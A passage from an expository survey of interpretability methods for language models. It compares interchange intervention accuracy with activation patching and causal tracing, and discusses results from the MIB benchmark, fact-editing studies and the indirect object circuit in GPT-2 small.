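where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues define it as an average over a probability distribution of swaps, so some kinds of swap can count more than others. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is simply the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

The normalised patching score uses the same patched run:

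score = (Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)) / (Y(x′) − Y(x)).

Every term in this formula comes from the network. IIA also has a term from the algorithm, H(x, S(x′)), which can't be computed by running the network.

A swap between two inputs with the same answer shows how the tests differ. In one example from the shape-matching task of Geiger and colleagues, the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each contains one matching pair and one differing pair, so both answers are False. But if the result for the first pair comes from the source, the algorithm treats both pairs as differing and answers True. A network that follows the algorithm should therefore also answer True, though neither input produces that answer by itself. The patching score is of little use here, because it divides by the difference between two runs that give the same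 answer.

They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it passes every such test, including all 531,441 combinations in which the results for the two pairs come from different sources.

### What an alignment specifies

An alignment has two parts, the first of which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations. These sets cannot overlap, and activations that match no variable go into a leftover set. The second part translates activations into values. A researcher has to specify this translation for inputs and outputs, such as which tokens stand for which numbers. For a site in between, the translation follows from real inputs, so whatever activation the site has on (1, 2, 3) translates to 3.

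This procedure fails if, for example, the site holds only a. Then (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3) produce the same activation there, but S is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so no consistent translation exists. Geiger and colleagues conclude that in such a case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

An alignment may ignore detail that the site contains, because it can translate different vectors to the same value. For example, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) may produce quite different vectors at the site, and both can translate to 3.

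A variable can also correspond to part of a vector. The researcher applies an invertible transformation (such as a rotation), swaps some of the new coordinates, and transforms the vector back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the rotation so that these swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Researchers can't test the claim that a network adds a and b first until they propose where the network represents the sum. A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can then mean either that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that they looked in the wrong place.

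### One swap and six hypotheses

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source is (4, 6, 8), with the answer 18. Suppose also that the site holds one of the numbers or the sum of two of them, and that the network takes everything else from the base. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume an idealised network that gives a logit of 10 to its answer and 0 to every other number. The logit of 18 minus the logit of 6 is then −10 on the base and 10 on the source.

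| The site holds | Answer after the swap | Logit of 18 minus logit of 6 | Patching score | Matches the prediction for a + b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| b | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| c | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| a + c | 12 + 2 = 14 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| b + c | 14 + 1 = 15 | 0 | 0.5 | No |

After the swap, the network's answer is neither 18 nor 6, so both have a logit of 0. The score is (0 − (−10)) / (10 − (−10)) = 0.5 in all six cases. It correctly indicates that the site carries some, but not all, of the relevant information. It cannot identify which information that is because it is the same in every case, whereas the predicted answers are all different.

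Real networks would not give all the other answers equal logits. If the patched network answers 15, it may also give 18 a fairly high logit because the numbers are close, and the six scores would then differ. But the differences would depend on which numbers the network treats as similar, and without a theory of that, nobody could infer a hypothesis from a score.

The predictions also depend on the choice of inputs. For example, the earlier source (4, 5, 6) gives the same prediction, 12, for both a + b and b + c. Such coincidences are rare across many random pairs. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, each of the five wrong sites in the table would pass the test for a + b in 5% to 10% of swaps.

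### Reading the answer instead of the score

A researcher who uses patching can reply that the swap itself produced all the information. The patched network answered 13, and the score doesn't show this only because it is calculated from two logits. Anyone who prints the network's top answer can see the 13 and compare it with the six possibilities.

This reply is correct, and it narrows the claim. The two experiments are equally informative if both researchers keep the full output. They can later calculate IIA from old patching data, using an algorithm that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. The test requires an algorithm that assigns an answer to each swap, and a comparison of those answers with the model's outputs.

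Making the prediction first still guards against explanations chosen to fit the result. An answer of 13 fits the hypothesis that the site holds a + b, but it also equals the base's answer plus 7 and the source's answer minus 5, so a researcher who looks for a rule after seeing the 13 will find several. Testing the chosen rule on new pairs also solves this problem.

A second limit applies to both researchers. As with complete mediators, no number of whole-site swaps can distinguish a network that holds the sum a + b from one that holds a and b separately and adds them later. Both networks output a′ + b′ + c for every pair of inputs, where a′ and b′ come from the source.

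Swapping part of the site can help. If some direction in the vector holds only a, swapping that direction gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which could not happen if the site held only the sum. Finding a direction that behaves like a + b proves less. Suppose two coordinates of the site hold a and b, with values 1 and 2 on the base and 4 and 6 on the source. Swapping only the direction that carries their total raises the total to 10 and leaves their difference at −1. The coordinates become 4.5 and 5.5, and the network answers 13 even though it had not yet added a and b.

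### Claims about a simpler model and claims about a component

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* divides published claims into two classes along these lines. The first contains claims, such as those based on interchange intervention accuracy, that a simpler model behaves like the network, including under interventions. The second contains the component claims described earlier, such as those from activation patching and causal tracing.

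For the first class, let I be an intervention on the simpler model and ω(I) the corresponding intervention on the network. The disagreement on input X is

Z = d(network's outcome on X under ω(I), simpler model's outcome on X under I),

where d is a measure of distance between 0 and 1. Fidelity is one minus the average disagreement:

F = 1 − E[Z].

If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, F is the interchange intervention accuracy. Other choices of d give credit for near misses.

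For the second class, recovery is the normalised patching score again, with g in place of Y:

Δ = (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the reported result is its average, E[Δ]. In the addition example Δ is 0.5 for all six sites, while F for the hypothesis a + b is 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest.

Because Δ is limited to this range, a harmful patch scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing. *Inference Dynamics* uses almost the same ratio for image classifiers but keeps values outside the range. It replaces the activations at the location of a visual cue with those from a copy of the image without the cue. The ratio measures the share of the cue-removal effect that the patch reproduces. The paper does not propose an algorithm for how the classifier uses the cue, and the ratio can be calculated without one.

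In the first class, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* counts pruned and compressed networks as simpler models, along with algorithms that a person would recognise. A compressed network with high fidelity is a good substitute for the original under the tested interventions, but it explains little if its variables mean no more to a reader than the original activations did. Causal scrubbing and circuit completeness tests are near the boundary between the classes, and the paper classifies them by the score the researchers report.

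F and E[Δ] are both averages over a stated population of inputs and interventions, so the same formulas for uncertainty apply to both classes. Under a standard bound, estimating either one to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly sampled swaps, if the researcher fixes that number in advance. In both classes, changing the population changes the claim. For example, swapping each variable of a simpler model with probability 0.1 tests the model under mild changes, while swapping with probability 0.5 is a much harder test.

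### The two tracks of a benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for each kind of claim. The circuit localization track compares methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. The causal variable localization track compares methods for finding where a network represents a variable of a proposed algorithm. Both use the same four language models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

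They also share four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track adds questions about cities from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark.

**Circuit localization.** Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The evaluation keeps the highest-ranked connections as the circuit and gives all the others their activations from the counterfactual input. If m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ an empty circuit, the faithfulness of C is

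f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

This has the same form as the recovery formula, with the circuit as the part that keeps its clean activations. A value of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the full network.

The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the curve with two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, which rewards methods for finding components that help. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful components may favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which rewards methods for reproducing the network's behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer.

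These are some of the distances, for which lower is better. The last column comes from a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
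|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all patches at once. The version with integrated gradients, which averages over several steps between the two inputs, did best overall. Information flow routes compare vectors without intervening on the network. Patching each connection in turn measures every effect exactly, but it did badly outside the first column. *MIB* offers two possible reasons: the method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

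In causal variable localization, each method must locate a variable, and the evaluation tests that location with interchange interventions. For example, one algorithm for addition carries the one. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base carries a one from 7 + 5 and the source does not, so replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The source's own answer, 77, is not used in the score.

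The multiple-choice algorithm has two variables, the position of the right option and the letter that the model outputs. Suppose the base has options A, B, C and D, with the right answer fourth, and the source has options K, P, T and Z, with the right answer second. Swapping the position should give B, the second letter in the base, while swapping the letter should give P. The researchers designed some input pairs so that the two swaps should give different answers.

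For cities, the algorithm stores the country, continent and language separately. If an intervention replaces the continent of Paris with the one from a source prompt about Tokyo, the network should output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language. The source prompts are either about a different attribute from the base prompt or are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city, so the correct prediction is generally not the next word of the source.

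These results for Llama-3.1 8B are interchange intervention accuracies in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer.

| Task and variable | Whole vector | Selected neurons | Selected sparse autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letter | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Multiple choice, position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
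| Cities, continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Cities, country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Addition, carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

"Neurons" here are the ordinary coordinates of a vector. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite a vector as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. They did no better than neurons on this benchmark. DAS did best. *MIB* calls this unsurprising because DAS is the only method compared that uses the algorithm to learn its features.

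Swapping the whole vector does poorly on the cities because the test also requires some answers to stay the same. Only half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and replacing everything about the city changes the answers to the other half too.

The addition results give this view its best support. On the first track, the circuits that the integrated-gradients method found in Llama-3.1 8B had a distance of 0.00 from the full network, averaged over addition and subtraction, so the researchers could locate the parts responsible for arithmetic almost perfectly. On the second track, however, the hypothesis that the same network carries the one when adding reached only 65% at the best layer, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance.

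The low scores do not show how the models add. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or that they represent it in a form the methods could not detect. The scores should also be compared with a baseline, since a site with no effect on the output would pass about a quarter of the tests. The carry always differs in half of the input pairs. The other half are random, so the prediction changes in only about half of those.

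An interchange test can use a logit difference as long as an algorithm predicts what it should be, so the type of output does not separate the two tracks. In the indirect object task, the algorithm predicts the logit difference from the subject's name and position, and the evaluation measures the squared error between that prediction and the network's actual logit difference. DAS had an error of 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.82 for swapping whole attention heads.

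*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to both tracks. On the circuit track, teams improved on earlier results by combining several methods or by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples, though no method was best on every measure. On the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS, which raised the average for the country variable in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% but did not improve results for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the network.

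### When the prediction is the source's own answer

In some interchange tests, the expected output is only the source's answer. In the multiple-choice task, for example, swapping the letter variable should always produce the source's letter. Similarly, in the pyvene example, swapping a direction should change the network's answer for Spain's capital to "Rome".

For such a test, the formula becomes

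IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(x, M(x′)) = answer to x′].

The high-level model is then the chain from the discussion of mediation, input → site → output. This version of IIA resembles the patching score, but it counts how often the output becomes the source's answer rather than measuring how far the output moves toward it. In the addition example, IIA would be 0 for all six sites because none of the answers is 18, so it would distinguish the sites no better than the patching score of 0.5 did.

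The test is also easy to pass in the last layers, where the vector at the final token largely determines the output. Replacing the whole vector there reproduces the source's answer without isolating any variable. In Llama-3.1, swapping the whole vector reached 100% at the best layer for the letter variable, but only 68% for the position.

Makou, Niu and colleagues use IIA in this way in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands to find out whether models process rare and common words differently, and included a control condition that mixed the bands.

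A circuit-finding method based on patching produced different circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two from the same band shared only 38.5%, and circuits from one band mostly worked on the others. Makou and colleagues concluded that the differences in structure did not indicate different mechanisms.

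To check this, they took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. They counted the intervention as a success if the model then gave the first prompt's target word.

| Model | Layer with the highest IIA (numbered from 0) | IIA, same band | IIA, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 5 of 0–5 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Pythia-160m | 11 of 0–11 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
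| Pythia-410m | 23 of 0–23 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Pythia-1b | 13 of 0–15 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 21 of 0–23 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

When patched into a run on common words, an activation from a prompt of rare words works just as well as one from another prompt of common words. Comparing the last two columns does not require a detailed algorithm. The test can also fail, as it did in layers 0 to 2, where the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.

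The high values alone are weaker evidence of how the models copy. In the three smallest models, the peak is at the last layer. If the swapped vector is that layer's output, it alone determines the prediction, so the patched run must give the same output as the source run, and IIA equals the model's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts. Makou and colleagues do report that the peak approximately matches each model's accuracy without patching, and they take this as evidence that the method detects where target information can be transferred. The peaks in the two largest models are more informative because two layers follow the peak in each, and those layers could have drawn on the base prompt.

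The site may still contain something relevant in the early layers, even though the IIA there is 0. An algorithm for this task might first work out the target's position and then copy the word from there. The target is the sixth word of every prompt, so swapping the position between two prompts would leave the answer unchanged, and the test would count that as a failure. Testing for a position variable would require prompts with the target in different places, as in the multiple-choice task.

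An IIA is more demanding the more often the algorithm's prediction differs from both the base's answer and the source's. In the addition example, swapping a + b gives 13, which differs from the two original answers, 6 and 18. In the copying experiment, the prediction always matches the source's answer.

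## What an effect found by patching or tracing supports

The 2026 papers that reserve "interchange intervention" for work with a high-level model describe activation patching and causal tracing as localization tools. On this account, the two methods show which sites affect a behaviour but not what those sites compute.

Many studies use patching to find which sites affect a model's output. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, researchers wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or name either matched the code or contradicted it. They patched residual stream vectors between the versions to look for sites "sufficient to shift the LLM's outputs", and presented the results as a way to narrow the search for later analyses. They did not propose an algorithm for how a model weighs a comment against the code, and locating the sites doesn't require one.

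But a map can also mislead. The best-known evidence of this concerns causal tracing and the editing of facts.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a subject's vector leads to a new answer. If a layer stores a fact, we would expect edits to that fact to work best there.

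Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this expectation one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they compared two measurements at the same layer:

1. **Tracing effect.** They added noise to the subject, restored five neighbouring MLP layers, and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. They took the highest value over all tokens.
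2. **Edit success.** They used ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. If p is the probability of the false answer, the score is (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across the nine edited layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

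These figures have an obvious weakness. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Other experiments in the paper largely answer this objection. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, on five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
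| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. It explained the most on fact forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing, but even there, ignoring the trace and editing an early-to-middle layer worked better. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero.

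### Why the two can disagree

Hase and colleagues suggested that tracing is meant to find which of the network's own activations carry the fact, and that this is a separate question from where someone can best edit the network to change the answer. They did not conclude that the traces were wrong.

The answers could differ because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose that layer 17 adds 3 to the logit of "Spain" relative to "Sweden" and that no other layer affects either. Restoring layer 6 in a noisy run would do nothing. But an edit that makes layer 6 subtract 5 would leave a total of −2, and the model would answer "Sweden". Real layers also transform what earlier layers wrote, so Hase and colleagues found it surprising that edits worked over such a wide range of layers. Their tentative explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

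If Hase and colleagues are right, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. This weakens one of Meng and colleagues' arguments, which used edits to a single layer to support their account of the middle MLPs, but it doesn't affect the tracing results. Hase and colleagues also credited tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

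Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme case. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at these heads worked much better than adding one at random heads. But when they trained the edits to be as effective as possible, 16 random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

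This result most weakens the evidence from trained edits, because they can take whatever value produces the desired output. In a patch between two prompts, the network computed the inserted value itself, so success depends more on what was already at the site. The untrained edits at random heads mostly failed, which fits this reading. But Wang and Veitch offer another explanation. They used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits, so a head that scored badly in the first step would also have received a poor edit.

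### How precise is a trace?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that some ways of locating facts help with editing and others do not. Methods that trace the output tend to select components that turn a stored fact into the required form of answer. After an edit to those components, the model may still output the old fact when the question or answer takes another form. Edits to the components that look the fact up were more robust. These findings support localization in general, but they give a reason to distrust a site chosen only for its effect on the output.

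More recent results suggest that traces are more reliable for broad regions than for single layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts, reports traces for the same fact in different wordings. The association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris appeared at layer 16 in one sentence, layer 12 in another and layer 20 in a third. For the Space Needle and Seattle, rewording the prompt moved the location from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but anyone using a method that edits one layer needs to know which trace to rely on.

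Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order. In all four models they traced, the early-to-middle MLPs stood out at the last token of the subject, and in both diffusion models, edits also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

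Causal tracing has fairly consistently identified the token, the type of component and the rough depth that matter. It has not reliably identified the layer that matters for a particular fact, partly because it usually restores five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Even a precise and repeatable effect supports a narrower claim than the phrase "the mechanism" suggests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, express what a patch establishes as

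E[p(y | do(h := h̃), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)].

Here h is the activation at the site, h̃ is its replacement, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value. The average is over prompts x. In words, replacing the activation changes the distribution of outputs.

They call such a site sufficient, but the formula requires only that the output changes, so a patch that damages the network would also satisfy it. Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, which requires the patch to restore the behaviour. A site is unique if no other site could serve the same function. In the OR gate, each input is sufficient in the stricter sense, but neither is necessary or unique.

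Testing both directions of a patch helps establish sufficiency and necessity. Uniqueness is harder to establish because it is a claim about all the sites the researcher did not choose. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are easy to check one by one, but they form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets (more than 10⁴³), too many to patch. A successful patch on one set shows that a sufficient set exists, but calling it "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, or at least that all the others are equivalent to it.

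### Do Pearl's three levels separate the methods?

Joshi and colleagues organise these claims with Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | General question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A vary with B? | Can a probe read the city from layer 5? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does patching layer 5 change the answers, on average? |
| Counterfactual | In this instance, would B have been different if A had been? | This model answered "Paris". What would it have answered if layer 5 had held its Colosseum activation? |

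Evidence from one level does not establish claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching and causal tracing on the second level. They also put the interchange interventions of distributed alignment search there, because these test a regularity over many pairs of inputs rather than a claim about an individual run. They place causal scrubbing and tests of necessity on the third level.

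Some researchers argue that evaluating a counterfactual takes three steps. The first, abduction, infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened. The second changes the variable of interest. The third predicts the result with those circumstances held fixed. In these researchers' view, patching supplies only the second step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

This reasoning suits patients better than neural networks. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered without a drug has to infer unrecorded facts about the patient. In a network that always gives the same output for the same input, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, so there are no hidden facts to infer, and the network itself is the structural model. A researcher can also rerun the same input under any intervention, as Vig and colleagues noted. If the model's output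 is sampled at random, the random numbers are another input to hold fixed.

So for the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher can answer the third-level question by running the patch. The same is true of the formula that Joshi and colleagues give for necessity on a single prompt x₀,

y(x₀ with h set to 0) ≠ y(x₀),

which takes one ablated run and one ordinary run to check. The answer does depend on the replacement value and on which other activations the researcher freezes. But those are choices that an experimenter can write down, and no hidden fact stands in the way. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers.

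Some counterfactual questions need more than a rerun of the model. For example, "What would the model have answered if it had taken the landmark to be the Colosseum?" is a question about a concept. The vector from the Colosseum prompt may carry the landmark's identity, its city, or something unrelated that differs between the two prompts. Answering the question therefore requires an alignment, which is a claim about which activations represent the landmark.

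The levels therefore do not separate patching from interchange tests. Joshi and colleagues put both on the second level, and the argument from determinism would move both to the third. Their reason for keeping interchange interventions off the third level would also apply to causal scrubbing, which likewise averages over swaps between inputs. An interchange test goes further than patching because it assigns a meaning to the site, which it can do on either level.

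In a pilot study in the same paper, Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the level of the evidence. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) used wording that belonged to a higher level than the evidence. The models agreed only moderately, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. In 76 of the 99 cases the gap was a single level, typically because a paper described a patching result with a word like "encodes". That wording goes beyond the evidence, but such cases usually lack support for what the activation means, and moving from the second level of evidence to the third would not supply it.

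### The audit of identification assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) approach the same problem from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. Their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, lists such conditions for each method:

| Method | Assumption | Meaning |
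|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Circuit completeness | The chosen components account for all the causal pathways |
| Activation patching | Pathway exclusivity | The patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits |
| Activation patching | Metric sufficiency | The measured output reflects the property of interest |
| Causal abstraction | Alignment faithfulness | The match between network and high-level model survives intervention |
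| Causal abstraction | Optimization validity | The search finds a real alignment and not a statistical artefact |

One of them read ten papers chosen to cover several kinds of interpretability research. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In five, the authors used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, to support a causal claim without saying what would make the score support it. Three more did this in part. Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, none had a section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 relied on a score in this way, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

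The second audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, but a section on assumptions would normally appear in the body of a paper. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu say the sample cannot show how common the problem is.

Their list is still useful if one asks which claim needs which assumption. A researcher who reports that patching one head raised the logit difference by 2 has measured that effect directly. The measurement doesn't depend on the circuit being complete, and if a dormant circuit becomes active during the patch, its contribution is part of the measured effect. The first two assumptions matter once the researcher claims that the head normally performs this function, or that a set of heads is the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues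 made the second kind of claim about indirect object identification. Lin and Liu recorded no test in their paper that could have falsified it, but the experiments suggest otherwise.

### Testing a hypothesis about the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues began with an algorithm that would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
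2. Remove any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Path patching had led them to four heads that steer the name-copying heads away from "John". They wanted to know what these four heads pass on. It could be the name itself (avoid "John") or its place (avoid the second name in the sentence). In an ordinary sentence the two always go together, so the researchers built source sentences that separate them. They patched the outputs of all four heads from these sources into the original sentence and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The names in this table are illustrative:

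| Names in the source | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| Anna, Peter … Peter | Unrelated | Same | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | The other name | Same | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | Same | Changed | −0.99 |
| Peter, Anna … Peter | Unrelated | Changed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | The other name | Changed | −3.16 |

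If the heads carried only the name, the first and fourth rows would agree. If they carried only the place, the first three rows would. The heads evidently carry both, and the place matters more. Changing both almost exactly reverses the network's preference, so that it now favours "John". A simple formula fits all six results with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name.

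"Place" is 1 if the place is the same and −1 if it has changed. "Name" is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name.

Wang and colleagues chose the two coefficients after seeing the six results, so the formula only describes those results. Their next experiment tested a prediction. They hypothesised that the information about place comes from earlier heads that detect the repetition. If so, patching those earlier heads from sentences with a changed place should do nearly as much damage as patching the four steering heads. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same places should do very little. As predicted, the first patch had at least 88% of the effect of patching the steering heads, and the second had less than 8%.

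They also used the algorithm to predict that a network that removes repeated names would make more mistakes when both names appear twice. To test this, they inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This result gives the algorithm some support. But taken literally, the algorithm would leave no name to output when both are repeated, and the network still gave the right one a higher probability about three times out of four. As the researchers acknowledge, someone could also have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

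### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of three heads with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching had identified these heads as copying the right name to the output, so removing all three should have ruined the network's performance.

Other heads had taken over, and the researchers selected eight of them and named them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original three, while the others are more varied, and one copies the wrong name. The backups contribute little while the main heads are working, so they score low in an intact network (an instance of the interaction term discussed earlier). Patching one head at a time had therefore missed their role. The researchers found the backups by testing a prediction of their hypothesis about the three main heads. The takeover clearly violates pathway exclusivity, as the original paper itself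 reported.

The discovery prompted a stricter test. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network, C the proposed circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. In other words, the circuit and the network should suffer equally from losing the same heads. If the network copes better, it must be using something that the circuit leaves out.

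With no heads removed, the 26-head circuit had 87% of the network's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. The gap stayed small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, building each one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the test.

The stricter test was needed because a circuit can score well when intact and still be substantially incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, had a gap of only 0.1 with nothing removed, which was better than the larger circuit's gap. But removing random sets of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

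### When a series of patches tests an algorithm

A series of patches tests a proposed algorithm when the algorithm implies a result for each patch and a plausible rival implies different results. The patches on the repetition-detecting heads meet this standard, because the two results should have been reversed if those heads passed on only the name. The patches between Python programs do not meet it, because no outcome would have contradicted a stated account of how the models resolve the conflict. Both studies used activation patching, but the criticism that "patching only localizes" is fair only for the Python study.

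The experiment with six source sentences is already close to an interchange test. It has two variables, the name and its position, and a site, the outputs of four heads. To complete the test, a researcher would fix the formula in advance and compare its predictions with the results of individual swaps on new sentences. The MIB benchmark's interchange test for this task works much like this, predicting a logit difference from the subject's name and position.

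The remaining difference is in precision. Wang and colleagues predicted a large average drop in one case and a small one in the other, which could be true of many algorithms. An interchange test compares the algorithm's output with the model's for every swap, so there are more chances to find a mismatch. Their patches also tested only part of the algorithm. The evidence about place concerns step 2, and for the copying in step 3 they relied mainly on attention patterns and the heads' weights. When they simulated a copying head attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time.

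## What passing an interchange test supports

Some wrong explanations pass an interchange test even though it checks many predictions. In the simplest cases, no swap exposes the part that is wrong. In others, the researcher trained the alignment, and that training made the predictions come true.

### Parts of an algorithm that never affect the output

Under the full definition of causal abstraction, the network and the algorithm must agree on every variable after an intervention, including intermediate ones. Interchange tests compare only the outputs, as Erik Jenner and colleagues point out in a comparison of methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Comparing intermediate values would require an explicit rule for translating each activation into a value, and interchange tests are practical largely because they don't need one.

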